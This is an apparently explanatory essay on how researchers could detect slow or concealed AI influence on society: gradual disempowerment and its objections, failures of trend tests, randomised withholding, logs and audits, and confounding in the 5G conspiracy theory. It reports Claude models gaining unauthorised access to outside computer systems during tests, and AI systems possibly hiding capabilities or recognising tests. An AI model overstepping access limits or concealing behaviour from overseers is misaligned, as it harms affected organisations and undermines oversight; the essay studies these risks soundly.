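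To find an effect of that size, researchers would have to start from the deaths. *Characterizing Online Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality among Youth* (2025) used a US suicide registry to study what young people had been doing online before they died. Researchers could search the same records for chatbot use and compare it with use among similar people who survived, as David Graham's team did with painkillers. The companies hold the chatbot usage records, and researchers would have to match people on how distressed they were before they began confiding in a chatbot.

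## AI influence that is slow or concealed

A researcher who suspects that a chatbot contributed to a suicide can start from the death and look for a log of the conversations. Some of the effects people fear from AI would involve no such event or log. They would come from thousands of systems at once, over decades, and would change things that are hard to measure, such as how much say people have in running their country.

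### Gradual disempowerment

The best-known account of such an effect comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the conference version of their paper "Gradual Disempowerment". They argue that humans could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
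2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human workers, officials and soldiers.
3. As AI replaces that labour, both kinds of influence weaken. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines has less reason to keep its citizens content.
4. Where the economy or the state already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
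5. A loss of influence in one area leads to losses in the others, as when companies use their wealth to obtain laws that make them wealthier.
6. If this continues, people end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate the influence they get from being needed, because every society so far has needed its people. This also means there is no historical baseline for a society that doesn't. The nearest comparison is oil-rich states that hardly tax their citizens, but even they need people to work and fight.

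The paper proposes indicators for the economy, culture and government. The economic indicators include AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour's and capital's, and the share of major company decisions in which AI plays a significant part. The cultural indicators include how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. The indicators for government include how complex laws have become, how much AI helps to write and enforce them, and how far voting still changes policy.

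Most of these indicators measure exposure to AI rather than human influence. If AI makes 80% of a company's decisions, the owners may still be getting what they want. The effect of voting on policy is a more direct measure of influence, but it could also mislead. If AI has changed what voters want, policy could follow public opinion closely while people have little real influence over either.

### Objections to the argument

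The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of the argument for gradual disempowerment unconvincing. Even if nobody earned a wage, people would still own the companies and machines and receive the income from them, and governments could tax anything AI systems earned for themselves. The result would be a small number of extremely powerful humans, which is a serious danger but a different one from humans losing power altogether. The essay also asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power if they had honest AI advisers to warn them. It guesses that a future in which everyone loses power, even though AI does what its developers intend, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what its developers intend.

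People can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. English kings noticed they were losing power, though, and Charles I fought a civil war over it and was beheaded. If humans fought a loss of power to AI in the same way, historians could easily date it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but ignore the protest movements and political conflict that could slow or reverse it. He expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds. If they do, the problem becomes easier to study, because the slower adopters could serve as a comparison group.

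Jedlička also stresses that people respond to what they expect from AI as well as to what it does, which makes its influence harder to study. If law firms stop training junior staff because they expect AI to do the work in five years, the effect begins before the technology arrives. An analyst comparing the years before and after its arrival would then count part of the effect as baseline.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests leaving much of the work until later, since a slow change gives people time to understand it and respond. This is reasonable only if someone can work out what is causing the change. People would surely notice if their votes stopped mattering, but it is much less certain that they could trace this to AI, because the usual tests work worst on slow, widespread causes.

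### Why the usual tests fail

When AI is adopted gradually, its influence has no clear start date. Suppose a score for how closely policy follows voters' wishes would have stayed at 100 without AI, but AI lowers it by half a point a year from 2025. In 2035, when the score is 95, a researcher decides that AI has become important and fits a trend to the previous ten years. The trend correctly predicts a score of 90 in 2045, so the researcher finds no excess change, although AI has lowered the score by 10 points.

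A baseline from before 2025 would help, if anyone had recorded the score then. But an ageing population or growing inequality might also produce a steady decline from 2025. Any two quantities that change at a steady rate are perfectly correlated, even if they are unrelated, so a close match between AI adoption and a smooth decline is almost worthless as evidence.

When nearly everyone is exposed to AI, researchers have no unaffected group to use for comparison. Even a shop that refuses to use AI has to match the prices of competitors that use it. Comparing countries is also difficult because there are only about 200, they trade with and copy one another, and the ones that adopt AI fastest tend to be rich. *Systemic Risks*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, adds that when many systems interact, it is hard to identify which one is causing a problem. It compares this to the 2008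 financial crisis, which came from the combined decisions of many institutions. In such a case, researchers might show that AI as a whole did harm but be unable to connect the harm to any one product.

AI can also distort measurements of social change. For example, an agency's staff might sort letters from the public by subject and find that 10% complain about automated decisions. If the agency then switches to an AI system that misses a third of these complaints, and the true share rises to 15%, the published figure will still be 10%. To catch the error, the agency would need staff to keep sorting a random sample of letters by hand, under the old instructions. AI can distort surveys in the same way, since it may now write the questions, answer some of them and summarise the results.

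### Deliberate concealment

All of this could happen without anyone hiding anything, in which case the records would be genuine but hard to interpret. A separate problem arises when a company, a government or, in principle, an AI system itself hides the AI's influence. The suspect may then be the one keeping the records, and may leave less evidence than Practice Fusion's staff did.

A concealed effect might also be spread thinly across places and causes. Suppose it adds 10,000 cases of illness a year, divided equally among 100 combinations of region and disease. If the number of cases in each normally varies by about 200 (one standard deviation), an extra 100 cases won't stand out in any of them. Adding the categories together helps. If they vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is

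200 × √100 = 2,000,

so the extra 10,000 cases are five standard deviations and easy to see. But a hard winter raises many kinds of illness at once. If every pair of categories has a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation of the total rises to about 6,600, and the same 10,000 cases could easily be chance. Researchers would also have to know which 100 categories to add together.

Public evidence on whether today's AI systems hide dangerous behaviour is limited. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and might recognise that they are being tested more often than it believes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that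 the risk of catastrophe from the models was low as of July, mainly because their capabilities were limited, but were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

### Evidence to arrange in advance

Some evidence would survive slow adoption, and some would survive concealment too, but somebody has to set it up before the harm occurs.

The most informative test is probably to withhold AI at random. A government bringing AI into 200 benefit offices, for example, could choose 20 at random to go without it for ten years. If AI lowered the quality of decisions by half a point a year, those 20 offices would end up five points ahead of the rest, and nobody would need to know when the decline began. The comparison also wouldn't depend on honest reporting by the AI company, provided that independent inspectors judged the decisions and checked that the 20 offices weren't using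 AI. It would miss any effect AI had on the benefit rules, since all 200 offices apply the same ones. The government would have to choose the offices before the rollout, because once every office has switched, the staff who know the old way of working start to leave. It would also need a rule for ending the trial early, in case AI helped claimants so much that withholding it was unfair.

Staged releases are easier to justify because everybody gets the system eventually. Regions still waiting serve as the comparison, as colleges still waiting for Facebook did during its expansion, but the order of release should be random. A staged release can reveal only effects that appear before the last region joins. A six-month release might pick up a jump in complaints or hospital visits, but it would not detect a loss of skill that takes five years. Companies already release products in stages for technical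 reasons, so the extra work is mostly randomising the order, lengthening the gaps and telling researchers the dates, all of which a regulator could require.

Independent measurements would show whether a trend is real or comes from the way AI now collects the data. For example, interviewers could question a random sample of people face to face, and pupils could take the same supervised paper test every few years. National statistics offices would have to run their old and new methods side by side before retiring the old ones, because they couldn't collect the overlapping data afterward. If the two methods agreed for five years and then diverged, the office would know to investigate.

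Preserved logs let investigators re-examine events that nobody thought important at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in a set that the search had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

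Even this search relied on AI to check AI, since Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first pass had flagged. The search found all four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring, but a search that catches only half of all incidents would do so about 6% of the time, and one that catches 80% would do so about 41% of the time. People could provide a separate check by reading a random sample of transcripts, including some that the first pass didn't flag.

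Researchers studying society could use logs to learn who was exposed to an AI system, which version they used and what instructions it had been given. Companies would also have to keep old models so investigators could rerun them. Lawmakers would need to decide how long companies must store all this, and who may see it, before anyone knows which records will matter. Storing the logs would put people's privacy at risk, because they contain private conversations. To guard against later tampering, a company could send an outside body a checksum of each day's logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. The checksum wouldn't show whether the logs were complete or accurate when it was made.

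Outside audits can test a company's account of its own systems, but a lot depends on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. METR had much more access for two later reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The public can't check much of the reasoning in the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR did have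 the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted this evidence.

Companies have to give auditors access to AI systems while the systems are still in use, or governments have to require it. Auditors who arrive after the harm can examine only what the company has kept. An audit of one company's models also can't show the combined effect of all AI systems on a country, so it has to be combined with measurements of the people affected.

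### The 5G theory

People who look hard for hidden AI influence will sometimes see it where there is none. RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023) recounts how false claims that 5G mobile phone masts were spreading Covid-19 led to attacks on masts in the UK early in the pandemic. RAND expects AI to attract similar theories because its workings are hard to explain and it comes from companies and governments that many people distrust.

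A map could make the 5G theory look convincing because population density is a confounder. Phone companies tend to build new networks first where many people live close together, and a respiratory virus spreads more easily there. The table shows 100 imaginary areas with equal populations, in which masts have no effect on health.

| Cases per 100,000 people | Areas with 5G | Areas without 5G |
|---|---|---|
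| Densely populated | 300 (40 areas) | 300 (10 areas) |
| Sparsely populated | 100 (10 areas) | 100 (40 areas) |
| All areas | 260 | 140 |

Areas with 5G have almost twice as many Covid-19 cases overall, but the difference disappears among areas of similar population density. Real density varies more smoothly than in this example, so an analyst who used only two categories would probably still see a small difference and might mistake it for an effect of the masts. The theory was also very unlikely from the start, because radio waves can't carry a virus. Moreover, Covid-19 spread in places that had no 5G.

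Regions that adopt AI early are likely to be richer and better educated, with more office jobs, so almost anything that differs between rich and poor regions will seem to result from AI. Income is an easy confounder to adjust for, but an analyst may not think of others, such as how quickly a region's employers take up new ideas of any sort.

False alarms also do harm. If officials had believed that 5G caused COVID-19 and switched off the masts, they would have cut people's phone and internet connections during lockdowns without stopping the virus. Wrongly blaming AI for a rise in deaths could likewise deprive doctors of a useful tool while the real cause continued to kill people.

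The right sensitivity for a test of AI influence depends on how people will act on its results. Suppose a government tracks 200 statistics, and AI has changed four of them. A sensitive test flags three of the four but also 10% of the other 196, so only 3 of its roughly 23 flags are correct. A strict test flags one of the four and 1% of the rest, so one of its roughly three flags is correct. The sensitive test is better if a flag leads to closer study, but it is a poor choice if a flag leads directly to a ban, because about 20 of the bans would be mistaken.

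### Gaps and missing evidence

People who suspect AI sometimes point to the part of a trend that known causes don't explain. That remainder includes the effects of every unmeasured cause, along with errors in measuring the known ones. Suppose stress at work caused all of a 10-point fall in wellbeing, but only 60% of the variation in the survey's stress scores reflects real differences in stress. If the errors are random, an ordinary regression will attribute only about 6 points to stress. The other 4 will seem to have an unknown cause, such as AI, even though stress caused them too.

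It is a mistake to treat missing evidence as proof of concealment. Suppose the probability that AI caused some trend is 10%, and that an audit would find traces of its influence 60% of the time if it did and 5% of the time if it did not. Finding traces would raise the probability to 57%, so finding none must lower it, here to about 4%. If no audit could detect the influence, finding no traces would leave the probability at about 10%. Finding none could raise the probability noticeably only if audits often found apparent traces when AI was not the cause.

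An audit can't test a person's suspicion of concealed AI influence if they would become more confident whatever it found. Believers in the 5G theory can defend it in the same way, by saying of every outbreak far from a mast that the authorities have hidden the mast. A person can avoid this by writing down, before the audit, which records should contain traces of AI influence and what result would change their mind.
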